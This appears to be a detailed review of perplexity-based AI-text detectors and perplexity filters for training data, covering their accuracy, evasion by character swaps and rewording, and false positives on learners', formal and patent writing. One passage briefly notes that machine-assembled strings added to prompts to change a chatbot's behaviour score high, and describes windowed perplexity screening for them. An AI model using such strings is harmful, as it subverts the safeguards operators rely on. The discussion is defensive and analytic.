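The most surprising token in the opening has a surprisal of 11.5 nats, while the expected surprisal at that position is only 4.5. Cross-perplexity rises when many next tokens are plausible, but it doesn't correct for a particular odd word that the prompt demanded. The correction works better later in the paragraph, once the subject has appeared in the text and the scoring models can condition on it.

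The four-word example from the theory section shows another limit of the Binoculars score. If both models give the words the neutral model's probabilities, the expected surprisal is 1.75 bits. The source that uses only the two most likely words has a score of 0.71, and the source that picks evenly from all four has a score of 1.29. But the source that uses only the first and third words has a score of 1, even though the model would also use the other two. Dividing by expected surprisal corrects for context, but it does not test whether the individual word choices look human.

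Hans and colleagues compared plain perplexity with Binoculars on three sets of human and ChatGPT texts, both with Falcon models.

| Texts | AUROC, perplexity | Machine texts found by perplexity at 1% false positives | Found by Binoculars at 1% | Found by perplexity at 0.01% | Found by Binoculars at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.00 | 94% | 96% | 86% | 93% |
| News | 0.99 | 90% | 100% | 65% | 95% |
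| Student essays | 1.00 | 88% | 99% | 78% | 98% |

Plain perplexity already ranked these texts almost perfectly. The advantage of Binoculars appears at low false positive rates, where a few unusually predictable human texts force the perplexity cutoff down. The figures for a 0.01% false positive rate need care because the news set has only 2,500 human articles, and 0.01% of that is a quarter of an article. In effect, the researchers set the cutoff so that it mislabelled none of the human articles. Even if the cutoff had come from other texts, no errors in 2,500 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.1%.

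Using two models does not by itself make a detector accurate. *Detecting the Machine* also tested subtracting a text's log-probability under a smaller model from its log-probability under a larger one, and the AUROC was 0.50 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.69 on Mistral-7B's. That score uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appeared, whereas cross-perplexity also uses the probabilities of tokens that could have appeared. When Hans and colleagues used the same Falcon model in both roles, the results were nearly as good as with two different models, which suggests that most of the accuracy comes from correcting for expected surprisal.

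### Where Binoculars fails

Binoculars relies on machine text having more predictable word choices than a base model's. A long text sampled directly from Falcon-7B's probabilities, without a prompt or any limit on unlikely tokens, would score about 1, as the average human text does. In practice, instruction tuning and limits on unlikely tokens usually make machine text more predictable than this.

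Results on GPT-4 conflict. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected 89.57% of GPT-4's texts in an existing collection of answers to instructions. When they generated new answers to prompts from that collection in March 2024, it detected only 54 of GPT-4's 129 answers, but 125 of Gemini's 129. The second sample is small, but chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from about 90% to 42%. The newer version of GPT-4 may have written less predictably.

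The scoring models also need enough training data in the language being tested. Hans and colleagues found that in languages that were rare in Falcon's training data, Binoculars seldom flagged human texts but missed many machine texts. La Cava and Tagarelli tested it on news articles in 18 languages. It missed 0.3% of machine texts in English and an average of 82% across all 18.

Human passages in a machine text cause more trouble. When Li and colleagues replaced 20% of each machine text with human passages at random places, the share detected fell from 92.0% to 58.8% for Binoculars and from 62.6% to 9.2% for log-perplexity. A few very surprising tokens can outweigh a long run of predictable ones in an average, so Li and colleagues limited how much each token could contribute. With this limit, Binoculars detected 85.7% of the mixed texts, but on RAID the limit improved Binoculars by less than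 one percentage point in each range of editing they tested.

A high score is not evidence of a human author. Hans and colleagues scored random sequences of tokens and got an average of about 1.35, which is further from the machine range than the scores of ordinary human writing. They regard this as correct behaviour for a detector of machine text, because a language model would almost never produce such a sequence.

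### The result on M4

Creanga and Dinu reported in October 2026 that Binoculars reached only 50.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.217 on M4. Taken literally, the AUROC means that Binoculars rated a random human text as more machine-like than a random machine text 78% of the time, so its scores separated the two groups in the wrong direction.

The most likely explanation is that the scores had the wrong sign. Low Binoculars scores indicate machine text, but standard AUROC software expects high scores to indicate the group being detected. Unless the sign is changed, a working detector gets an AUROC below 0.5. With the sign changed, the AUROC would be 0.783. *Detecting the Machine* had the same problem with its perplexity scores before reversing them.

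Other results on M4 also suggest a reversal. Creanga and Dinu found lower GPT-2 perplexity in machine text than in human text, and their perplexity-based detector had AUROCs from 0.50 on Wikipedia to 0.76 on research abstracts. Hans and colleagues had found Binoculars more precise on M4's ChatGPT texts than the detectors published with the collection.

The accuracy of 50.3% does not settle the question. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a reversed test with a cutoff halfway between the two averages would label about 29% of an evenly split sample correctly. The observed accuracy instead suggests that the cutoff lay far to one side and gave almost every text the same label, which could happen if the cutoff did not suit the scoring models.

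A real reversal is still possible, because Binoculars divides log-perplexity by cross-perplexity. Machine texts with slightly lower log-perplexity but much lower cross-perplexity than human texts would score higher. Most of the machine texts in this sample come from Bloomz, which had the highest median perplexity of all the generators that Keleş and Kutlu compared. Creanga and Dinu do not state which way they read the score, which cutoff they used or which models did the scoring, so readers cannot rule out a reversal. Even an AUROC of 0.783 would be much worse than the results on ChatGPT's stories, news and essays.

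### Comparing a text with altered copies

DetectGPT, a detector from 2023, estimates expected predictability by changing the text. A second model replaces some of the words to make a set of slightly altered copies, and the scoring model then calculates the log-probability of the original and of each copy:

DetectGPT score = log p(original) − average log p(altered copies)

The method is based on the idea that machine text lies near a local peak of probability. A model tends to produce words to which it assigns high probability, so most replacements make the text less likely. A person's wording follows those probabilities less closely, so a replacement may make the text either less or more likely. This property is called probability curvature because it describes how sharply probability falls around the text.

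The copies keep the subject and most of the wording, so a strange request affects them about as much as it affects the original. This removes part of the missing-prompt problem, but not enough in the capybara example. Hans and colleagues got a DetectGPT score of 0.14, below the cutoff of 0.17, so DetectGPT labelled the paragraph as human.

The method also assumes that the scoring model has roughly the same peaks as the generator. In *MAGE*, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.92 when GPT-J-6B both wrote and scored the texts. With many different generators, the AUROC fell to 0.57. Mireshghallah and her co-authors found, using the same kind of score, that a well-chosen scoring model can reduce this drop.

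Fast-DetectGPT avoids making copies. At each position it uses a model's probabilities to calculate the log-probability that an alternative token would have on average, and how much this would vary. The score is the log-probability of the actual text minus the total expected value, divided by the standard deviation:

Fast-DetectGPT score = (log p(text) − expected log p) / standard deviation

If the same model supplies both the probabilities and the expected values, the numerator of this fraction is the entropy gap multiplied by −N. Fast-DetectGPT, the entropy gap and Binoculars are therefore closely related, and all three depend on how well the scoring models' predictions approximate those of the unknown generator.

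Dividing by the standard deviation makes the score depend on the text's length. If a text differs from expectation by the same amount per token throughout, the numerator grows in proportion to the number of tokens, N, and the standard deviation in proportion to √N, so a text four times as long would score twice as far from zero. The Binoculars score would stay the same, although a longer text would make it more reliable.

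### Comparing a text with its shuffled version

La Cava and Tagarelli's detector, Luminol-AIDetect, shuffles the sentences within each paragraph of a text but keeps the paragraphs in place. If the text is a single sentence, it shuffles the words. A small model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, calculates the perplexity of the original and shuffled versions.

The detector calculates the sum, difference, ratio, log-ratio and percentage change of these two perplexities. La Cava and Tagarelli had already fitted two curves for each measure, one to its values in human texts and one to its values in machine texts from the same genre. The detector checks which curve makes each of the new text's values more likely, then labels the text as human or machine according to the majority of the measures.

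They expected shuffling to disrupt machine text more, because models generate each token to follow closely from the text before it. In most of their data, perplexity rose more for machine texts. The comparison should also reduce the effect of an unusual subject, since the original and the shuffled version contain the same words. The sum does not reduce this effect, because an unusual subject raises both perplexities.

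La Cava and Tagarelli compared the detectors on unaltered RAID texts from eight genres.

| Detector | Human texts labelled machine | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Log-likelihood with a trained cutoff | 4.8% | 5.0% |

One passage of the paper swaps the meanings of the two error rates, but its formal definitions and other results fit the meanings given here. Luminol-AIDetect wrongly flagged fewer human texts than Binoculars but missed more machine texts. It did worst on research abstracts, missing 15.3% of machine texts.

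The detectors differed most on machine texts that had been altered. After La Cava and Tagarelli swapped letters for identical-looking ones from other alphabets, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each missed 97.9% of machine texts, while Luminol-AIDetect missed 0.6%. Such swaps make a text very hard to predict, and the first two detectors classify hard-to-predict text as human. But La Cava and Tagarelli altered only machine texts. Without the same test on human writing, it is unclear whether their detector flags disguised machine text specifically or any text with strange characters.

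Replacing words with synonyms was harder for all three. Luminol-AIDetect missed 31.6% of these texts, against 70.3% for Binoculars and 73.4% for Fast-DetectGPT.

Published error rates for the same detector can also differ widely on the same benchmark. For RAID texts with alternative spellings, La Cava and Tagarelli report that Binoculars missed 0.6% of machine texts. Li and colleagues report that it missed 21.3%, even though they allowed a higher false positive rate. The two teams selected their texts and set their cutoffs differently, which may explain some of the gap. A gap this large makes it hard to trust small differences between detectors.

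Luminol-AIDetect does not need a model that resembles the generator, but the user must know the genre of a text and have human-written and machine-generated examples of that genre to fit the curves. The result also depends on the scoring model, since replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 raised the false positive rate by about six percentage points.

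## Human writing that scores as machine-like: second-language writers, patents and famous texts

A perplexity test can label human writing as machine-written if the text is predictable. A learner may know only one way to say something, a professional may have to use prescribed wording, or a writer may quote a passage that appears thousands of times in a model's training data. The best-known evidence concerns English essays by Chinese learners, which have low perplexity and which detectors flagged far more often than essays by American schoolchildren. Later work supports both findings but leaves it uncertain how much the low perplexity explains the higher flagging rate. In Czech, however, learners write less predictably than native speakers.

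### Seven detectors and 91 TOEFL essays

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven popular detectors in March 2023, including GPTZero and one from OpenAI. They used two sets of human essays that predate ChatGPT: 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, usually aged 13 or 14. The TOEFL is an English exam for non-native speakers.

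On average, the detectors labelled 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. If the detectors had erred independently, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most, so they probably responded to some of the same features. Liang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL and found that those 18 essays scored significantly lower than the other 73.

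They then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and to simplify the words in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

| Essays | ChatGPT's edit | Average share flagged before | Average share flagged after | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | Richer word choice | 61.22% | 11.77% | Rose |
| US eighth grade | Simpler word choice | 5.19% | 56.65% | Fell |

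After the first edit, only one TOEFL essay still had all seven detectors against it.

The same happened with ChatGPT's writing. Liang and colleagues had it write 31 college application essays, and the most successful detector caught all of them. When they asked it to rewrite the essays in literary language, perplexity rose and the highest detection rate fell to 13%. Asking it for more advanced technical language in scientific abstracts cut the highest rate from 68% to 28%.

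Liang and colleagues also tested whether the pattern extends to professional writing by scoring the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, and the difference remained after adjusting for reviewers' ratings. This evidence is weaker than the rest. The p-values of 0.035 and 0.033 come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them, putting both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The country where an author works is also only a rough guide to the author's first language. The study reports no detector results for these abstracts.

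### Whether low perplexity caused the errors

The gap between 61% and 5% is a correlation, since the two groups of writers differed in first language, age, topic and type of exam, and any of these could affect a detector. The comparison among the TOEFL essays is better because they all come from the same exam. Even so, an essay with low perplexity probably also has a small vocabulary and many stock phrases, and a detector could respond to those rather than to perplexity itself.

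Only the editing experiment deliberately changed the texts. Each essay kept its topic and original author, so the experiment shows that wording affects detection results. But rewriting an essay with richer vocabulary changes its word choice and style as well as its perplexity, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of perplexity. Isolating that effect would require edits that change only perplexity, or a detector known to use nothing else.

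ChatGPT's role as editor also complicates the results. The simplified American essays contained ChatGPT's wording, so some of the 56.65% may have been correct detections of machine text. That can't explain the TOEFL result, because the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays ChatGPT had reworked than of the originals, which learners had written alone.

Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and note its small samples. Most of the detectors they tested used GPT-2 as their underlying model, so the error rates apply to one generation of tools.

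### Larger samples of learners' English

*Learning to Write Rationally* (Tang and van Hell, 2024) supports the finding on perplexity with a much larger sample. Tang and van Hell used GPT-2 to score 11,000 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages, along with 400 essays by native English speakers on similar discussion topics. Essays by the least proficient writers had the lowest surprisal, and surprisal rose with proficiency towards the native level. It also varied with the writer's first language, even after an adjustment for proficiency.

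The direction of this result is more credible than its size. In the regression, the three groups of learners score 1.7 to 4.0 bits per token below native writers, which would give native essays 3 to 16 times the perplexity. When Al Ali and colleagues rescored the essays from the 2023 study with their small Llama model, the TOEFL essays scored only about 0.7 bits per token below the American ones.

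Tang and van Hell also measured the average entropy, or expected surprisal, of GPT-2's predictions. It was highest for the least proficient writers, even though the words they chose had lower surprisal. This could be a problem for Binoculars and similar detectors, since lower actual surprisal and higher expected surprisal would both move a weak writer's score towards the machine range. Tang and van Hell did not test this with any detectors. The variance of surprisal within an essay, which is related to burstiness, hardly differed with proficiency.

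Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a commercial editing service. They compared 135,389 manuscripts with the versions that native-speaking editors returned. About half were academic papers and more than a third were application documents. The table gives false positive rates for four of the 13 detectors on the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which Park and colleagues treat as free of chatbot text. The log-likelihood detector is effectively a plain perplexity test.

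| Detector | Original manuscript | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE's trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

At least for these manuscripts, correcting for expected surprisal did not put second-language writers at risk. But the rate near zero may partly reflect a strict cutoff, and the rate near 100% suggests a cutoff that would flag almost any academic prose. Park and colleagues warn that the absolute rates depend on how they set the cutoffs. They also had no manuscripts by native speakers, so the 99.8% rate can't measure bias against learners.

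Comparing scores before and after editing is more informative, because the author and content stay the same. Editing moved the log-likelihood scores towards the machine side, and heavier editing moved them further. Park and colleagues suggest that correcting a manuscript makes it more predictable. The shifts were small, and the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in them for any detector. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that the paper links to when describing its data.

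Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found a clearer effect with smaller edits. Minimal grammar corrections to non-native essays raised a trained detector's estimated probability of machine authorship by 15 to 21 percentage points. The increase was about three times as large as for native writing that was already fluent.

Correcting a learner's errors lowers surprisal because it replaces unexpected forms with expected ones. The 2023 experiment made learners' English more native-like by enriching the vocabulary, which raises surprisal because rarer words replace common ones. This may be why it reduced the number of flags. A learner who fixes the grammar but keeps the simple words could therefore make the text look more machine-like.

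A detector built for a particular exam may avoid much of the problem. In 2024, Yang Jiang, a research scientist at the testing organisation ETS, and three colleagues studied essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They trained detectors to recognise ChatGPT's answers and compared how the detectors treated native and non-native speakers of English. They report an overall accuracy close to 100%. If non-native speakers wrote a sizeable share of the human essays, their false positive rate must have been far below 61%. There could still be a smaller difference between the groups, which would only be visible in separate error rates.

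### Czech learners score higher than native speakers

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech. They matched 450 essays by learners who had studied the language for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by Czech schoolchildren. They also compared 29 essays by advanced learners with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18. They tested three detectors: a classifier based on word frequencies, a version of the Czech language model RobeCzech that they had trained to label texts, and the commercial detector Plagramme. They ran Plagramme on at most 100 essays from each set, and also on the English essays from the 2023 study.

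| Essays | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Flagged by word frequencies | Flagged by RobeCzech | Flagged by Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, learners | 3.48 | 32.5 | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Czech, native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 24.3 | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Czech, advanced learners | 2.97 | 19.5 | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Czech, native, aged 16–18 | 2.85 | 17.3 | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
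| English, TOEFL | 2.50 | 12.2 | – | – | 23.1% |
| English, US eighth grade | 2.99 | 19.9 | – | – | 0.0% |

Values for the two languages are not comparable, because the scoring model and its tokenizer handle English and Czech differently.

Czech learners' essays were less predictable than those of native schoolchildren, the reverse of the English result. Al Ali and colleagues attribute this to the learners' mistakes. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammar and spelling mistakes make it less predictable, because a model gives low probability to the pieces of a misspelt word. The mistakes have the larger effect in Czech, which has many more word endings to get wrong than English. Advanced learners, who make fewer mistakes, wrote much more predictable essays than other learners, and their essays were not significantly less predictable than those of native speakers of a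 similar level.

In Tang and van Hell's English data, the weakest writers had the lowest surprisal, whereas in Czech the less advanced group had the higher surprisal. So even if the Czech learners were weaker than the TOEFL candidates, that probably doesn't fully explain why their results differed. The contrast fits the idea that the balance between mistakes and vocabulary depends on the language, although the two studies used different scoring models and defined proficiency differently.

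None of the three detectors consistently flagged Czech learners' writing more often than native speakers'. The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference, since a detector that wrongly flagged none of 29 essays could still have a false positive rate of about 10%. Genre mattered more than first language for the word-frequency classifier, which flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT but 8.7% of the learners' essays.

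An earlier version of the RobeCzech detector did seem biased against learners, correctly labelling 52.4% of their essays and 71.6% of the schoolchildren's. But the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, a formatting character that looks like an ordinary space. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced these with ordinary spaces, accuracy on the schoolchildren's essays fell to 42.4%, below that for the learners. They then retrained the detector with random characters added to the texts, and the table shows the results for that version. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports a similar case in Russian, in which removing a text's emphasis markers changed a confident machine verdict to human, although every character of the wording stayed the same.

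### Where the Czech and English results conflict

The two studies largely agree on the English essays. The TOEFL essays have lower perplexity than the American ones under both GPT-2 XL and Llama. A detector from 2025 still treated the groups differently, flagging 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the 88 American ones. Al Ali and colleagues' finding of no systematic bias applies only to Czech.

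Comparing 61% with 23% overstates the improvement since 2023, because the first figure is an average over seven detectors and the second belongs to one detector that the researchers picked for its good performance. The best detector in 2023 had a false positive rate of 48% on the TOEFL essays.

The studies conflict on whether second-language writing generally has low perplexity. Liang and colleagues attribute the low perplexity to limited vocabulary, which would apply to learners of any language. The Czech essays show that mistakes can raise perplexity by more than limited vocabulary lowers it.

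The two studies also suggest different causes for the errors on English. In 2023, the essays that every detector flagged had especially low perplexity. Plagramme's scores on the English essays had almost no correlation with perplexity (between 0 and 0.04). They may depend on exam phrases, simple sentence structure or something else common in TOEFL essays. Both findings can be true, since the detectors differ, but the second means that a detector could be biased against learners of English without using perplexity.

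### Formal prose and patent claims

Native speakers also write predictably when a genre demands it. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) argues more generally that a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist revising a paragraph are not samples from one stable source.

Smirnov trained a detector on labelled texts and tested it on formal essays by native English-speaking students. The detector gave the median essay a 99.5% probability of being machine-written. It flagged 40% of the essays at a cutoff set for a 1% false positive rate, but only 5.5% at a cutoff set to catch 90% of machine texts like those in its training data.

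Smirnov also measured how often several scores rate a random formal human text as more machine-like than a random informal one. A score unaffected by formality would do so half the time. Plain log-perplexity did so 67.5% of the time, Binoculars 45.4% and Fast-DetectGPT 32.8%. Smirnov's explanation is that the best test, as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, needs the text's probability under both the human and the machine source. Perplexity approximates only the machine probability, so it treats predictable text as machine-like even in genres where human writing is just as predictable.

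Patent claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects, are a more extreme case, and the corrected scores failed on them too. *The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) compared 500 granted European telecommunications patents with 500 counterparts that language models generated from five kinds of prompt. All three detectors labelled most of the human-written claims as machine-written.

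| Detector | False positive rate on patent claims |
|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 80.5% |
| Binoculars | 78.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 61.3% |

Banerjee attributes this to patent law. Article 84 of the European Patent Convention requires claims to be clear and concise, which discourages drafters from varying their words, since a synonym in a claim could suggest a different part of the invention. The rule leads drafters towards the even, predictable prose that models produce.

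The main experiment used scoring models small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card with 8 GB of memory, since patent offices and law firms may have nothing larger. To check whether the small models caused the errors, Banerjee repeated the test with Falcon-7B and GPT-J-6B, the scoring models from the detectors' original papers, and the detectors still failed. They also failed with a different generator, and on patents about medicines, organic chemistry and wind power, where the false positive rate averaged 84.6%.

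These checks make it unlikely that one weak scoring model or one technical field caused the problem, but they do not show that Article 84 did. A later claim also usually restates part of an earlier one before adding a detail, and this repetition alone can lower perplexity sharply. Granted patents are public, so the scoring models may have seen some of them during training. Comparing claims with the descriptions in the same patents would help separate these causes, because the rule on conciseness does not govern descriptions in the same way.

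Banerjee also trained a classifier on seven measures of linguistic complexity, excluding perplexity. It labelled 74.0% of texts correctly but wrongly flagged 28.1% of human texts. Perplexity alone, at a comparable cutoff, was 13 percentage points less accurate, at about 61%, which is not far above guessing.

Kirichenko tested more directly whether the instructions for a piece of writing affect how machine-like it seems. Four families of models wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks, each under several sets of instructions, from a neutral technical brief to a request to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko compared texts by the same model on the same task, which kept the author constant. Changing the instructions shifted the scores from all four scoring methods, three in one direction and the fourth in the other. Because all the texts came from models, the comparison doesn't show how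 much a strict brief changes a human drafter's score.

### Famous texts

Detectors can also mistake a human text for machine writing because the scoring model has memorised it. A lower Binoculars score means that a text looks more machine-like. In the programming walkthrough *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Binoculars*, the 52-word Preamble to the US Constitution, written in 1787, scores 0.474, while a paragraph about capybaras by GPT-4 scores 0.757.

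Copies of the Preamble appear on many web pages. Training adjusts a model's probabilities to favour the words that come next in its data, so after enough copies the model can predict almost every word of the passage. The passage has low surprisal because people have reproduced it so often, not because of how it was written.

Dividing by expected surprisal doesn't stop memorised texts from scoring as machine-like, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that at every position both Binoculars models give the correct next token a probability of 95% and spread the other 5% evenly over 100 tokens. A memorised text always continues with the most likely token, which has a surprisal of 0.05 nats. A text sampled from the models would contain one of the unlikely tokens about one time in 20, with a surprisal of 7.6 nats each, so the expected surprisal is about 0.43 nats per token. The memorised text's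 score is 0.05 divided by 0.43, or about 0.12. The division corrects for predictable contexts, but a memorised text matches the models' top predictions more often than their own samples would.

Scoring models trained on more data should give machine-like scores to more widely reproduced human texts. A larger training collection includes more of these texts, such as speeches, prayers, song lyrics and software licences, and more copies of each, so a newer model may have memorised passages that an older one did not. This follows from how training works, but the walkthrough does not measure it, since it tests only one famous text with one pair of models. An older scorer such as GPT-2 cannot have memorised anything published after its training, but it may still have memorised the classics.

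Text outside the training data can also score as machine-like. Smirnov's detector flagged 72.3% of scripted dialogues that were not in its training set, and it flagged human answers from that set no more often than similar answers outside it. Memorisation makes text extremely predictable, but ordinary predictable writing can also score as machine-like, to a lesser degree.

A teacher can recognise the Preamble or find it with a search engine. A quotation inside an original essay is harder to detect from the essay's average score. Suppose an essay has a log-perplexity of 2.99, the average for the American eighth-graders under Llama. If the student replaces a fifth of it with a famous passage that scores 0.5, the essay's score falls to about 2.49, almost exactly the average for the TOEFL essays.

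## Filters that treat very high perplexity as a warning sign

Text can also be too unpredictable to look like ordinary writing. Engineers treat very high perplexity as a warning sign when cleaning the web pages that train language models and screening the prompts that people send to chatbots. Both kinds of filter catch garbled text, but they also flag product lists, code, specialist jargon and short messages with typos, because a very high score shows only that a text does not match what the scoring model learned.

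### What can make a text score very high

A single wrong letter can give a short text very high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd". Reversing the meaning less than doubles the perplexity, while a typo that readers could easily overlook multiplies it by almost eight. Spelling errors in Czech learners' essays also raise perplexity, but by less.

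Scrambled text scores high for a similar reason, as do incoherent samples drawn from a model's full range of tokens. Some spam also scores high, such as pages of long keyword lists meant for search engines. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, looked at the most extreme texts that a perplexity filter picked out of Dolma, a large collection of mostly web text. Many seemed at first to be written in proper sentences but made no sense when read closely.

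Good writing, such as poetry or text in another language, can have high perplexity if the scoring model was trained on little like it. La Cava and Tagarelli found that their detector did worse on multilingual text when they replaced GPT-Neo with GPT-2, which they attribute to GPT-2's heavily English training data. In such cases, most of the score reflects how much the text differs from the model's training data, and the writing itself may be quite regular.

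Finally, some strings score high because a program assembled them to change a chatbot's behaviour, and nobody was meant to read them.

### How a few tokens dominate an average

Suppose every ordinary token in a text has a surprisal of 3 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 20. Someone then adds a string of ten tokens, each with a surprisal of 12 nats, or a probability of about one in 163,000.

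| What the average covers | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens only | 3.00 | 20 |
| 200 tokens, including the string | 3.45 | 32 |
| 30 tokens, including the string | 6.00 | 403 |
| A 10-token window with half the string | 7.50 | 1,808 |
| A 10-token window with the whole string | 12.00 | 162,755 |

The string makes up a third of the tokens in the 30-token text but two-thirds of the total surprisal. In the 200-token text the string is easy to miss, because the text's perplexity of 32 is about the average that Shetty and colleagues measured for human books under GPT-2 Large.

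Windowed scoring solves this problem by averaging over short stretches of text and taking the highest average. The string then stands out however long the text is, and the window's position shows where to find it. But longer texts have more windows, and so more chances of a false alarm. If 1% of ordinary windows exceed the cutoff, and windows are independent, about 18% of ordinary 200-token texts will have at least one window above it. A web address or a formula can also produce a spike, so knowing where a spike is doesn't tell you what caused it.

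### Cleaning web text

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) used perplexity to sort pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They first removed duplicate paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text, and identified each page's language. They then scored the pages with a 5-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the four before it. They trained a separate model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. Within each language, they split the pages into three equal groups by perplexity, called head (lowest), middle and tail (highest).

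The cutoffs had to differ between languages because scores were much more spread out in some languages than in others. Wenzek and colleagues suspected that these differences reflected the size of each language's Wikipedia rather than the quality of the pages. The English model had about 45 times as much training text as the Gujarati one.

Wenzek and colleagues found perplexity a fairly good guide to quality. Journalism and other well-written text landed in the low-perplexity head. When they trained word representations on each group and tested them on English analogies, the head scored 77.9, the middle 74.2 and the tail 62.0. But the high-perplexity tail also contained valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as blog comments in a spoken style and specialist forums full of jargon. They therefore labelled pages by perplexity and did not delete any on that basis, although later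 projects did delete high-perplexity pages.

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the most predictable pages are the best ones to train on. They ranked an already cleaned sample of Common Crawl by perplexity and trained new models on the bottom, middle or top of the range. The bottom, where text is most predictable, generally gave the worst results. With a scoring model of 52 billion parameters, training on the middle 50% gave a test perplexity 0.97% better than training on everything, and the middle 30% did nearly as well.

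That gain is small, and test perplexity can be a poor measure of it. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) instead tested the trained models on 33 question-answering tasks. They measured the perplexity of the training text with a model of only 125 million parameters, then kept half of the text. For Dolma, the half with mid-range perplexity worked best. For the Pile, which includes many scientific papers and much computer code, the half with the highest perplexity worked best. Training one-billion-parameter models on that half raised the average task score from 13.73 to 15.62 but made test perplexity worse.

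The Pile result also shows that a high score depends heavily on the scoring model and that technical writing is not inherently unpredictable. Keeping the high-perplexity half cut the shares of biomedical papers from PubMed Central, arXiv papers and GitHub code by at least a factor of three, so at least five-sixths of that material must have been in the low half. In *CCNet*, by contrast, specialist forums were at the high end. The most likely reason is that Ankner's scoring model was trained on a random sample of the Pile, including papers and code, whereas the *CCNet* models were trained only on Wikipedia.

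Recent projects still use such cutoffs. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes a code-completion model, discards the 5% of training examples with the lowest perplexity because a model has already learned them, according to the paper, and the 5% with the highest because they contain more errors. It repeats the selection for each model family. *LegalOne* (2026), on models for legal reasoning, drops every document with a perplexity above 30 under a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same cutoff under GPT-2 Large would reject the average human book.

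Seo and colleagues point out that a model used to score perplexity is least reliable on text unlike its training data, which is the kind of text a noise filter has to judge. Their alternative counts only how common each token is in the whole collection, and discards documents whose tokens are unusually common, unusually rare or unusually distributed. Filtering 6 billion tokens this way took 0.25 hours, compared with 216 hours of GPU time for a perplexity filter, and models trained on the result did slightly better on average across 20 benchmarks.

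Whether the word-frequency filter rejects a page also depends on how much similar text is in the collection. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese Wikipedia articles to an English collection, the filter classed nearly all of them as outliers if they amounted to 1% of the English text. It began to accept them once there were enough, although the articles were no better written.

*CuraWeb* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by having a model rate each web page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. Removing pages that fell below the cutoff on any of these reduced the collection from 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion documents.

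Text that looks worthless can even help. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added web documents with their words shuffled to a pool of 670 million tokens. This hurt very small models. But models with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better with the shuffled documents, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn from shuffled text which words belong together. They also found that large models eventually did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of five filtered versions. This is only indirect evidence against perplexity filters, because none of the five filters used perplexity, and the experiments were small by current standards.

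### Whose pages a filter removes

A filter that compares pages with Wikipedia also favours some groups of writers over others. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites on which the creators describe themselves, and ran ten common filters on a page from each. One was a 5-gram perplexity filter like that of Wenzek and colleagues. The table shows the share of pages on each topic that this filter removes when it cuts the worst-scoring 10% of all pages, and the share it keeps when it retains only the best-scoring 10%. If topic made no difference, every figure would be 10%.

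| Topic of the website | Removed with the worst 10% | Topic of the website | Kept with the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion, women | 24% | Law | 24% |
| Online stores | 23% | Research, universities | 20% |
| Equipment | 21% | Religion | 19% |
| Furniture, jewellery | 20% | Music | 18% |

Among individual creators, the filter removed jewellery designers' pages most often (17%) and kept law clerks' pages most often (30%). It was slightly more likely to remove pages by people in less prestigious occupations. This effect was statistically significant and also appeared with four other quality filters.

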